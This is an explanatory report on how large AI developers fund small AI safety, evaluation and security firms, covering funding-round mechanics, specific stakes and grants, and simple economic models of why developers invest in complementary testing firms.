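# Large AI developers' investments in small safety and evaluation firms

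## What does it mean for an AI developer to invest in a safety or evaluation firm?

Large AI developers are companies that train their own leading general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A much smaller industry of safety and evaluation firms tests those models, studies how they work inside, monitors them in use, or builds defences against their misuse. Developers have long been customers of these firms, and some have recently become owners as well. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models. This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy all of Promptfoo, whose software helps businesses find security holes in their own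 AI applications.

People use the word "invest" both for buying part of a firm and for taking it over, which ends its separate existence. Developers can also pay small firms in several other ways, some of which involve no shares.

### What the small firms sell

Testing and red-teaming firms look for dangerous abilities and weak defences in a model, and sell their findings to its developer, to governments and to businesses that use it. (Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission.) Irregular, for instance, runs controlled simulations of cyberattacks, some to measure how useful a model would be to an attacker and others to measure how well it withstands an attack. OpenAI has drawn on this work in the system cards for GPT-5 and earlier models, according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. A system card is the public document in which a developer describes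 a model's behaviour and risks.

Interpretability firms sell tools for seeing what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Their customers are mostly organisations that build or adapt models. Goodfire's platform, Ember, lets users access a model's internal workings and change its behaviour directly. The Arc Institute, an early collaborator, worked with Goodfire on a model of DNA.

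Monitoring firms sell software that watches AI systems at work. Their customers are organisations that run more of these systems than people can supervise. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes Watcher, a product that reads the logs of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and flags more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and dangerous code. Safeguard firms sell filters that block harmful behaviour as it happens, chiefly to businesses whose models deal with customers or confidential data.

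Benchmark firms write standard sets of problems that anyone can use to score and compare models. Developers, research funders and public bodies pay for these benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* lists benchmark design and model evaluation as paid services.

Few firms fit only one of these categories. Gray Swan, a spin-out from Carnegie Mellon University, sells an automated attacker called Shade and a real-time filter called Cygnal. It trains both on the output of a public competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models, according to Link (2026), *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, published on the company's own site.

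Some of the best-known organisations in the field are non-profits, which have no shares to sell. METR, which measures what AI agents can do unaided and whether people could lose control of them, is funded by donations. Apollo Research was also a non-profit project, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, because it expected demand to outgrow what a non-profit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). The change allowed it to sell shares, which it did, but none of the five large developers above is among the investors it named.

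*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probably a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, work full-time on specialised outside evaluation of the most advanced models. It puts METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. In a field this small, one developer hiring one team affects everyone.

### How a funding round works

A young company usually raises money in rounds. In each round it sells new shares to several investors at one price. The lead investor negotiates that price and the other conditions, and outlines them in a short document called a term sheet, as Carta's *Term sheets* describes. The other investors, called participants, join on those terms. The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the cash.

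In an invented example, the founders and staff of a testing firm own all 8 million of its shares. Investors value the firm at $40 million pre-money, or $5 a share, and put in $10 million for 2 million new shares, which makes the post-money valuation $50 million. The founders and staff's stake falls from 100% to 80%, a reduction that investors call dilution. If the lead investor supplies $7 million of the $10 million, a large AI developer $1 million, and others the rest, the lead owns 14% of the firm and the developer 2%.

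If the firm does well, it might later raise $50 million at a pre-money valuation of $200 million. The new investors would get a fifth of the company, and every existing holding would shrink by a fifth, so the developer's 2% would become 1.6%, worth $4 million. Many investors hold a pro rata right, which lets them buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage. The developer would have to spend another $1 million in this round to stay at 2%.

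Holloway's *Essential Terms* warns that investors often say "valuation" without specifying whether they mean pre-money or post-money. If the $40 million valuation had been post-money, the same $10 million would have bought 25% of the firm instead of 20%. Public announcements usually give the size of the round and the investors' names but not each investor's share, so outsiders can't work out who owns how much. Irregular (2025), for example, announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, with other participants.

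### What a shareholder can see and decide

Buying minority stakes in start-ups is called corporate venture capital when the buyer is an operating company. A minority stake is less than half of the firm, and what the investor gets with it depends heavily on the contract. A useful starting point is NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020), the American venture capital trade association's template for a start-up's first large funding round.

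Under that template, the lead investor names a director, and the firm needs the consent of a set proportion of the new shareholders before it can sell itself or change its charter. An optional clause also requires the firm to get the approval of the investors' director before it replaces an executive, changes its main business, or sells or licenses important technology outside the ordinary course of trade. An investor with 2% can't exercise any of these rights alone. A "drag-along" clause obliges small holders to vote for a sale once the required majorities approve it, so a developer with a small stake in a testing firm could, in principle, have to vote for that firm's sale to a rival.

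Investors' rights to information are separate from their votes. Investors above a certain size receive regular accounts and a budget, and may visit the firm and talk to its staff, but the template withholds all this from competitors. Lawyers at MoFo call this exclusion important when the investor has a competing business. A large AI developer may well count as a competitor of an interpretability firm, depending on the wording of a private contract. Developers do interpretability work in-house, and Goodfire recruited from the teams doing it at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some large investors also negotiate a board observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. An observer does not owe the firm a director's duty of loyalty, and the firm can exclude the observer to protect trade secrets.

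Side agreements can matter more than the shares. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, draws on contracts the agency used its legal powers to obtain. They cover Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The report describes partnerships that gave the investor a right to be consulted, confidential revenue data, or places for its engineers inside the other company. One of the companies called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Those investments ranged from about $2.5 billion to nearly $14 billion, and the AI developers received the money. A developer that makes a much smaller investment in a testing firm has less to bargain with, although it controls access to its models, which the firm badly needs.

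### The forms the money takes

| Form | What the developer gets | What the small firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Direct minority stake | Part ownership and a share of any rise in value; votes, unless the contract removes them; sometimes accounts, a director or an observer | A slice of ownership, some privacy and, with a big investor, the freedom to sell itself or change course without consent |
| Fund run with a venture firm, such as the Anthology Fund of Menlo Ventures and Anthropic | Early acquaintance with many start-ups at once; the venture firm would normally handle terms and any board seat | Ownership, as in any round, and some of its distance from the developer |
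| Full purchase | The product, the code, the staff and the customers | Its separate existence, including the power to say no to the new owner |
| Acqui-hire (a purchase made mainly to employ the staff) | A working team; the product may matter little | Its people; customers may lose the product |
| Service contract | A defined piece of work, such as a test report or a set of problems | Staff time, and sometimes ownership of the work or the right to talk about it |
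| Grant | Research it would like to see done, and goodwill, but no shares or votes | Little on paper, though it may come to rely on the next grant |
| Free computing credits or model access | Outside testing of its models at little cost to itself | No ownership, but some dependence on continued access |

The arrangements in the table that involve no shares can still cause problems, as the case of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, suggests. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems from Epoch AI. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns them and can see both questions and solutions, apart from a held-out set, while Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch staff member acknowledged that the contract had barred Epoch from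 disclosing who was paying until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model, and said Epoch should have bargained harder. Although no shares changed hands, Epoch gave up ownership of its best-known product and, for a time, could not tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems who was paying. It has since admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access lowered confidence in OpenAI's scores. In *What is Epoch*, it promises to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to offer AI companies equal access. Epoch still works for developers, and its *Our funding* lists 2026 projects for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

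Non-profits disagree about whether to charge AI developers. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens from them (tokens are the units of text by which developers meter and price their models). FAR.AI, a research non-profit, charges developers because it believes free work would subsidise private companies. Its policy, set out in *We are committed to transparency*, combines the fees with independence safeguards. Both non-profits still depend on developers for access. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an evaluator whose future access depends on good relations may feel pressure to soften its findings, even if the developer owns no shares in it.

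A developer can also fit several rows of the table at once, as the firm's shareholder, its customer and the supplier of the models it tests. Looking only at the stake would miss most of that relationship.

### Two readings of the same payments

There are two common ways to understand why this money matters, and they lead to different expectations about what happens after a deal.

On the spillover interpretation, a developer that invests in a safety firm funds work that the whole field can use, including companies that did not pay for it. The firm hires more researchers and improves its tools, then sells them to the developer's rivals as well, or publishes its methods for free. Outside testers who work with several companies can also carry good practice from one to the next. If this interpretation is right, the firm should continue to serve its investor's competitors on similar terms after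 the deal, keep publishing, and grow and retain its staff. Its tests should also appear in the system cards of developers that own no stake in it.

On the absorption reading, the investment mainly brings people and ideas into the developer. A small stake gives the developer an early look at a team, and if the team is good, the developer hires its members or buys the firm. The FTC staff found something close to this motive in the larger deals they studied, where one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" it could learn from until its own models could compete. Safety firms are vulnerable to absorption because they recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the developers. METR has to compete directly with AI labs for staff, its founder writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. Signs of absorption would be researchers leaving for the investor, less frequent publication, a product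 that works best with the investor's models, the investor's rivals no longer buying from the firm, and eventually a full purchase.

Evidence of this kind needs a comparison before it supports either reading. Gray Swan's tests already appear in 11 recent system cards, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and no large AI developer is among the named investors in its $40 million round of May 2026. A firm can therefore be used across the field without a developer's capital, so wide use of a firm that has such capital proves little by itself. The same is true of departures, because a researcher who leaves a safety firm for its investor might have gone there anyway. Large developers recruit from every firm in the field, including those they have never funded.

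An investment can absorb a small firm's people and still benefit others. OpenAI is taking in Promptfoo's team and technology, but it has also committed to keep building Promptfoo's open-source testing tool, which anyone may use. If OpenAI maintains the tool equally well for people testing other companies' models, they will benefit too.

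## Which investments have large developers made so far?

Since August 2024, large AI developers, or funds closely tied to them, have bought minority stakes in at least six small firms that work on AI safety or security. Only one of the six, the interpretability start-up Goodfire, studies AI models themselves. The other five protect company software, office workers or public health from attackers, who increasingly use AI. The investments are small compared with what the developers spend elsewhere, and some of the money came from others.

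### The Anthology Fund

Anthropic's name appears most often through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund for start-ups that it launched with the venture firm Menlo Ventures in July 2024. Anthropic's launch announcement describes the fund as "financed by Menlo", so the money invested is not Anthropic's. Anthropic contributes advice and free use of its models, which its head of developer relations, Alex Albert, called "compute credits and technical guidance" in Menlo's press release on the first group of companies, carried by AIwire (2024).

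Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation* sets out the fund's terms. Investments start at $100,000, and the fund can lead a funding round or join one led by another investor. Each start-up gets $25,000 in credits for Anthropic's models, regular contact with Anthropic's staff, and a place at demo days that Anthropic's leaders attend. Start-ups don't have to build on Claude, Anthropic's model. Those that do well can get much more money from Menlo, which put $15 million into the first company to "graduate" from the programme, according to Menlo Ventures' *Inside Anthology Day*.

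The credits have since risen to $30,000, according to Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025). By October 2025 the fund held more than 45 companies. If 45 companies had each received $30,000, the credits would total $1.35 million at Anthropic's list prices, and would presumably cost Anthropic less to provide. In return, Anthropic meets dozens of young companies early and gets them used to its products.

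Menlo also has its own financial interest in Anthropic's success. It has invested in Anthropic repeatedly since 2023, and in 2024 it put more than $500 million into a single round, partly through a vehicle raised solely for that purpose, Newcomer reports. Menlo's 2025 update lists three kinds of bet for the fund, one of which is supporting investments in "companies with strategic benefit to Anthropic". A start-up that takes Anthology money therefore has an investor whose largest interests may lie with Anthropic, even though Anthropic owns none of the start-up's shares.

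Trust and safety tooling is one of the Anthology Fund's five areas of interest, alongside AI infrastructure, new applications for particular industries, consumer products and projects with broad social benefits. The first group had 18 companies, and *Menlo Ventures Reveals Cohort Backed By $100 Million Anthology Fund* (Chowdhry, 2024) lists the ten that Menlo named. Most of the ten make business or consumer applications, such as tax software, radiology tools and a nutrition app. The two related to safety or security are Goodfire and Astrix, which secures "non-human identities", the accounts and keys that programs use to log in to other programs. Those accounts and keys matter more as companies let AI agents act on their behalf.

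At Goodfire, an investment through a fund came before a direct one. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the firm's first funding round, a $7 million seed round that Menlo joined (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Menlo invested through the Anthology Fund, and eight months later Anthropic bought shares in its own name.

The Anthology Fund's clearest security investment of 2026 is RunSybil. Khosla Ventures led the company's $40 million round in March, and the fund took part (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*). RunSybil's software agent attacks a customer's live applications as a hacker would, exploring the system, testing the logins, and combining small weaknesses into a route to sensitive data. Anthropic's own product, Claude Code Security, checks source code for known flaws before a company releases it, so a customer could sensibly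 use both.

RunSybil's founders came from large developers. Ari Herbert-Voss joined OpenAI in 2019 as its first security research hire, and Vlad Ionescu led teams at Meta that staged attacks on the company's own systems. A fund associated with a third developer then helped finance RunSybil.

### OpenAI's stakes

OpenAI has invested in three firms, through the OpenAI Startup Fund and, in one case, directly. All three defend people against the misuse of AI, and none sells tests of AI models.

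Adaptive Security came first. The OpenAI Startup Fund and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led its $43 million round in April 2025, and Long (2025), in *We’ve Raised $43M from a16z & the OpenAI Startup Fund*, calls this OpenAI's first investment in a cybersecurity company. The OpenAI fund later added money that brought the round to $55 million, as reported by Chowdhry, in *Adaptive Security*. In December 2025 Bain Capital Ventures led a further round of $81 million. The OpenAI fund joined again, and so did NVentures, the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Cooley's *Adaptive Security Raises $81 Million Series B* (2025). (Cooley is the law firm that advised Adaptive.)

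Adaptive helps companies resist social engineering, in which an attacker tricks an employee instead of breaking into a computer. Generative AI makes such attacks easier because it can fake a manager's voice or face and write convincing messages in bulk. OpenAI sells this kind of technology, so it has a clear interest in someone selling a defence.

The other two firms work on biological threats. Valthos raised $30 million in seed funding in October 2025. Built In's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025) names the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund as leaders of the round. PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* quotes a Valthos blog post that names the same three investors. Valthos's software analyses biological sequences, such as the genetic code of a virus, so that governments and drug companies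 can recognise a threat and adapt medicines quickly.

A month later OpenAI itself led a $15 million seed round in Red Queen Bio, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). Red Queen Bio plans to use leading AI models and automated laboratories to map the biological threats that AI could make possible and prepare medical countermeasures in advance. It grew out of the biotechnology company HelixNano, and its other investors include Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*. A vaccine prepared in advance might help even if someone made a pathogen using a rival's model or one that anyone can download, where OpenAI's own safeguards would not apply.

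As with the Anthology Fund, the money in the OpenAI Startup Fund does not all come from the developer. *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a directory entry by Everything Startups, describes August 2026 reports of a second fund of $400 million that, unlike the first, has OpenAI as its only investor. The stakes in Adaptive and Valthos predate those reports. Future stakes bought by such a fund would be easier to interpret, because they would not also reflect other investors' wish for a return.

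### The stakes side by side

| Firm and product | Round | Buyer and role | Need it meets for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire: interpretability tools | August 2024, $7 million | Anthology Fund, participant | Knowing what happens inside a model |
| Astrix: security for software accounts and keys | In the fund by December 2024 | Anthology Fund | Businesses can give AI agents access more safely |
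| Goodfire | April 2025, $50 million | Anthropic, participant; Menlo led | As above |
| Adaptive Security: defence against deepfakes and phishing | April 2025, $43 million, later $55 million | OpenAI Startup Fund, joint lead | Less harm from misuse of generative AI |
| Valthos: biodefence software | October 2025, $30 million | OpenAI Startup Fund, joint lead | Faster response to biological misuse |
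| Red Queen Bio: countermeasures to AI-enabled biological threats | November 2025, $15 million | OpenAI, lead | Protection if model safeguards fail |
| Adaptive Security | December 2025, $81 million | OpenAI Startup Fund and Nvidia's NVentures, participants | As above |
| RunSybil: automated attacks on live software | March 2026, $40 million | Anthology Fund, participant | Finding holes that AI-equipped hackers could use |

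The sums are for whole rounds, not for the developers' own shares of them.

The table omits the holdings of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which also invest in start-ups (Microsoft has a venture fund, M12), so six firms is a minimum for the industry. It also omits acquisitions, such as OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, and Meta's 2025 stake in the data company Scale AI, which was closer to a takeover than to the deals above.

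Some employees of large developers also invest their own money in these firms. Google engineer Jeff Dean has personally invested in RunSybil. RegTech Analyst's *LocalGlobe backs $13m raise for agentic security firm Trent AI* lists an OpenAI staff member and a director at Amazon's cloud business among the individual investors in Trent AI, which secures AI agents. Business Standard reports that the early backers of Pramaana Labs, whose software checks AI answers by formal proof, include a Google DeepMind vice-president and a Microsoft corporate vice-president. These investments may well help a founder get a meeting, but they give the employer no shares or votes. They suggest that people inside the large developers think such firms are worth investing in, which is some evidence about the firms but very little about the developers' strategy.

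### How much of the start-up money goes to safety

Safety and security companies make up a small share of the Anthology Fund. Menlo Ventures' *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (2025) reports a portfolio of more than 45 companies, 12 of them new that quarter. It describes the new companies as working on AI for biology research, payments, systems integration, customer service and computing marketplaces, and does not mention safety. If Goodfire and Astrix were the only relevant holdings at that point, they made up about 4% of the fund's companies. Companies not yet announced could raise that figure, but not by much unless an unusually large share of them worked on safety or security.

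Menlo Ventures' Anthology Fund has also invested in Basecamp Research, a company that uses AI to design medicines. The venture firm S32 led Basecamp's $140 million round in September 2026. BioSpace's *Backed by NVIDIA and Anthropic, Basecamp bags $140M to advance AI-designed drugs* named Anthropic as an investor, but the corrected press release from Basecamp Research (2026) instead lists the Anthology Fund, along with Nvidia. The mistake is understandable, since Anthropic is a partner of Basecamp and helped build its biological dataset. Counting investments from headlines would wrongly credit Anthropic with the fund's stake.

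That Basecamp round was larger than all the Goodfire and RunSybil rounds in the table combined, which total $97 million. Nobody has published the Anthology Fund's share of each round, so we can't tell whether it put more into Basecamp than into safety. The totals do show where investors more broadly expect large returns.

OpenAI's fund seems to invest in security slightly more often, though the count is rough. IncubatorList's directory entry *OpenAI Startup Fund* lists 22 investments by June 2026. Adaptive and Valthos would make up 9% of these if the directory counts companies, or 18% if it counts payments, since Adaptive received three and Valthos one. These figures exclude Red Queen Bio because the reports name OpenAI itself, not the fund, as the investor. The fund's best-known holdings are in other fields: Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor; the legal software firm Harvey; and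 the robotics companies Figure AI and 1X.

OpenAI is reportedly putting an initial $500 million into The Deployment Company, a joint venture that helps businesses adopt OpenAI's software, with an option to add up to $1.5 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*). The initial $500 million is nearly three times the $181 million that all investors together put into the four rounds in which OpenAI or its fund bought into Adaptive, Valthos and Red Queen Bio.

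### Money that buys no ownership

Developers also pay for outside safety work without taking shares. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026), which puts some distance between OpenAI and the choice of projects. OpenAI also runs a Safety Fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027 that offers outside researchers stipends, technical support and access to its models (Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic,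 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced more than $5 million for 11 recipients from its AI Safety Fund, or roughly half a million dollars each on average. The recipients include Apollo Research, for software that monitors an AI agent's outward behaviour for signs that it is secretly pursuing its own goals, and the California Institute of Technology, for detecting biological threats (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The credits that come with Anthology money belong in this group too. Grants like these pay for early research that a venture fund would usually turn down because it may never become a product.

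### The evaluators missing from the list

The firms that most directly test and red-team large developers' models don't appear in the table. Alice, which attacks models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere to find their weaknesses, raised $140 million in August 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital, according to Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*. That is more than any round in the table. Irregular and Gray Swan are also absent, as are companies that write benchmarks, monitor AI agents at work or sell filters for harmful output.

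METR and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, are non-profits, so they have no shares to sell. A testing firm with several developers as customers can raise money from ordinary investors, and it might lose one customer by selling shares to another. It is less obvious why no developer appears among the named investors in firms that sell monitoring or filters, since those products serve any business that uses AI and depend less on a reputation for neutrality. The developers may prefer to build such tools themselves.

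Anthropic mostly obtains evaluations by paying for them or granting access. In September 2026 it announced a plan with the consulting company Accenture in which each would commit $1 billion over five years to evaluating advanced models. Neither company is buying part of the other, although headlines such as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) called the plan an investment. The money funds a team of embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the developer with access much like an employee's. They can watch models during training, talk to staff and report incidents. For now Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and Accenture can also work for other developers, according to NewsBricks' *Anthropic & Accenture Plan $2Billion Investment in AI Safety*. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, about twice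 what Goodfire and RunSybil raised from all their investors in the three rounds above.

A month later Anthropic began to give a METR team similar access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition covers evaluators that own part of a developer, whereas every stake in the table is one that a developer holds in another firm. The condition that matters for small firms is the one about dependence. Accenture has annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars and could lose the Anthropic contract without much harm, but losing a contract a hundredth of that size would do serious harm to a testing firm with twenty employees.

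## Why invest in a firm whose product complements your own?

Large developers are probably not investing in small safety firms to profit from the shares. Even if OpenAI had supplied all of the $15 million that Red Queen Bio raised, and that stake had tripled in value, the $30 million gain would be only 6% of the $500 million OpenAI is reportedly putting into The Deployment Company.

In 2002, the innovation theorist Henry Chesbrough distinguished between strategic and financial objectives for corporate investment, according to Global Venturing's *Balancing strategic and financial value*. A company invests strategically to raise the sales and profits of its own businesses, and financially to earn a return on the shares. According to *Strategic Investing and Financial Contracting in Start-ups*, a corporate investor's strategic aims can often work against the start-up's interests. For example,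 a financial investor wants a testing firm to sell to everyone at the best price it can get, while a strategic investor may prefer that it charge less or serve fewer customers.

The most obvious strategic benefit of testing is that it makes AI models easier to sell. Two products are complements when one becomes more valuable as the other gets cheaper or better. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, raise demand for hotel rooms there.

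### What cheaper testing is worth to a developer

Suppose a developer sells access to its model at price p, and a separate firm sells testing at price s. Every customer needs both, so customers care only about the combined price. If both were free, 100 customers would buy, and each dollar added to the combined price reduces that number by one, leaving 100 - p - s customers. Neither company has production costs.

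The developer's profit is its price times its number of customers, p × (100 - p - s). Profit is zero when the model is free and when p reaches 100 - s, where nobody buys. It peaks halfway between those prices, so the developer's most profitable price is (100 - s)/2.

When testing costs 20, the developer charges 40, attracts 40 customers and earns 1,600. If the price of testing falls to 10, the developer charges 45, attracts 45 customers and earns 2,025. The testing firm's price cut earns the developer an extra 425, even if the developer never makes money on its shares in that firm.

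The testing firm's revenue falls from 800 to 450, so it won't cut its price to please a small shareholder. But customers also spend time on installation and retraining, which the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky counts as part of a product's price in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). Suppose the 20 consists of a fee of 10 and staff time worth another 10, and an investment pays for software that needs no staff time. The testing firm still charges 10 but has 45 customers instead of 40, so its revenue rises from 400 to 450. The developer gains the same 425 as before.

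Better testing can have the same effect as cheaper testing. If customers would pay 10 more for a well-tested model, the developer would again charge 45 and earn 2,025.

### The free-rider problem

Now suppose four developers sell equally good models, charge the same price as the single developer did, and share the customers equally. The testing firm serves all of them. When its testing improves, the total gain is still 425, but the developer that paid for the improvement gets only a quarter of it, about 106.

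If the improvement costs 200, the four developers together would gain from making it, but none would pay for it alone, because each gains only 106. Each would rather let another pay, since it would still get its 106, which economists call free-riding. Price competition makes the problem worse, because developers that undercut each other pass the gain on to customers.

A developer can get round the problem by taking a small stake alongside other investors. If it supplies 50 of the 200 and venture firms supply the rest, it gets back 106. Goodfire's 2025 round, with Anthropic among several investors, was structured this way. But if the venture firms would have supplied the whole 200 anyway, the developer could have kept its 50 and still gained 106. On these grounds, a small stake makes sense only if the developer's money, name or technical help makes something happen that otherwise wouldn't.

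Developers can also split the cost. If four developers each contributed 50, they would cover it, and each would gain 56 net. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund works roughly this way.

An exclusive deal gives a single developer much more reason to pay. Suppose the testing firm offers its better service only to the investor's customers, who now pay 55 for a tested model while customers of the other three developers pay 60. If every customer switched and the rivals held their prices, the investor's profit would rise from 400 (its quarter of the original 1,600) to 2,025. In practice rivals would cut prices or find another tester, so the gain would be smaller. The testing firm would also want compensation for the customers it gave up. People using other companies' models would lose access to the better tests, so the deals most attractive to an individual developer are often the ones that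 spread safety tools least.

### Why a developer might buy the whole firm

So far the testing price has been taken as given. If one testing firm has no competitors and sets its own price, both companies end up charging 33.3, for a total of 66.7. Only 33.3 customers buy, and each company earns 1,111, or 2,222 between them. A single owner of both businesses would charge 50 in total, attract 50 customers and earn 2,500. The lower price would also leave customers better off.

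A model developer and a testing firm that set their prices separately charge too much because each ignores the other's losses. When the testing firm raises its price, some customers also give up on the model, and the developer loses those sales. A single owner would bear both firms' losses, so it keeps the combined price lower. Economists call this the Cournot effect, after the French mathematician who described it in 1838.

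| Who sets the testing price | Testing price | Model price | Customers | Developer earns | Testing firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside forces, at 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Outside forces, at 10 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 2,025 | 450 |
| Competing testers, down to zero | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| One independent testing firm | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| One owner of both | 50 for the two | (included) | 50 | 2,500 for the two | (included) |

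The developer may gain more from competition among testers than from buying the testing firm, though. The firm's owners already earn 1,111 and won't sell for less, so the developer can gain at most 278 from the purchase. If many testers competed until their price reached zero, the developer would earn 2,500 without buying any of them, which is 1,389 more than it earns with a single independent tester.

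This is the reasoning behind Spolsky's advice that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A commodity is a product that many sellers offer in much the same form, so none of them can charge much for it. Spolsky's examples include IBM, which built its personal computer from standard parts and published the specifications so that other companies could make compatible add-ins. Microsoft refused to give IBM an exclusive licence for its operating system, so it could sell the same system to every company that copied IBM's machine. Competition among those companies pushed down the price of computers.

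The essay *Laws of Tech* presents this strategy as an alternative to vertical integration, in which a company takes over its suppliers or the makers of related products. It suggests that Spolsky took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

A developer following this advice would fund several competing testers or an open-source tool instead of one firm. Spolsky gives two reasons this might disappoint. Software is hard to turn into a commodity because users get attached to small details, and a company that has built its checks around one testing tool will find it costly to switch. Free software also takes programmers' time, which someone has to pay for.

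In the model, small, passive stakes do little to lower prices. Suppose the developer owns 20% of the independent testing firm and has no say in its decisions. Because it now collects a fifth of the testing revenue, the developer lowers its own price to 28.6 to attract more customers. The testing firm responds by raising its price to 35.7. Customers pay 64.3 in total, only slightly less than the 66.7 they would pay without the stake. If the developer paid 222 for its shares (a fifth of the 1,111 the testing firm would earn without the stake), it would end up about 58 worse off than if it had not invested. Developers that buy small stakes must therefore expect the money to improve the testing, or have some other reason to invest.

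### Where the model breaks down

Some of the simplifications could reverse the conclusion, but others affect only the size of the numbers. For instance, if the developer spent 20 on computing for each customer, the fall in the testing price from 20 to 10 would bring it 325 instead of 425.

The case for buying a testing firm assumes there is only one developer. In practice, the firm may earn most of its money from its owner's rivals and their customers. If the owner stops serving them, it loses that revenue unless the customers switch to its model. If it keeps serving them, the rivals may not want a competitor's subsidiary to see their unreleased systems.

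The model also assumes that customers don't care who owns the tester, but some buyers pay for testing because it comes from someone other than the seller. Quite a small loss of trust would erase the advantage of a merger. If joint ownership made every customer willing to pay 6 less for a tested model, a single owner would earn 2,209, less than the 2,222 that the separate companies earn together.

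Testing does not always complement a developer's product. A report that a model can help with cyberattacks may delay its release or deter buyers, so the developer has less commercial reason to pay for tests that could produce such findings. These tests are often the most important for safety.

OpenAI's stakes in Adaptive Security, Valthos and Red Queen Bio don't fit the model well, since people don't need biodefence software to use ChatGPT. These firms might help OpenAI by reducing the harm that AI does, and so the risk of public anger or harsh laws. But every other developer would benefit too, even without investing, so free-riding should be at its worst here. OpenAI still led the Red Queen Bio round, so its reasons must include a benefit it doesn't have to share, such as a better reputation, or a concern about misuse that goes beyond profit.

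### When a start-up should accept the money

A start-up with several offers can turn a developer down, and *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models when it should. In the model, a corporate investor can offer benefits that an ordinary venture firm can't, but its interests may conflict with the entrepreneur's. A contract can't specify everything an investor might do to help or hinder a start-up, so the entrepreneur has to consider what the investor will want to do.

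If a start-up's product complements the corporation's, the corporation gains from the start-up's success through both its shares and its own sales. It will want to help, so the entrepreneur should take its money. If the product is a mild substitute, which would take a few sales away from the corporation, the entrepreneur does better with an independent venture firm. If it is a strong substitute, the best arrangement is for the venture firm to lead the investment and do the active work while the corporation only contributes money. The entrepreneur can then expect a higher return than with a mild substitute, partly because a corporation facing a serious threat will pay more for a stake.

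Masulis and Nahata (2013), in *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, examined 273 pairs of a start-up and a corporate investor, covering 177 start-ups that went public between 1996 and 2001. The investor's parent company was a potential competitor in 45% of the pairs and made complementary products in 52%. Start-ups gave competitors a smaller share of board seats, even after adjusting for the size of the investment, and kept more seats for their own managers and founders. They also charged competitors a higher price for their shares.

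The sample includes only firms that went public, and at most a fifth of venture-backed firms do. It would therefore miss start-ups that a competitor's investment had crippled. Masulis and Nahata doubt that this seriously distorts their results, because competitors had invested in almost as many of the successful firms as complementary companies had.

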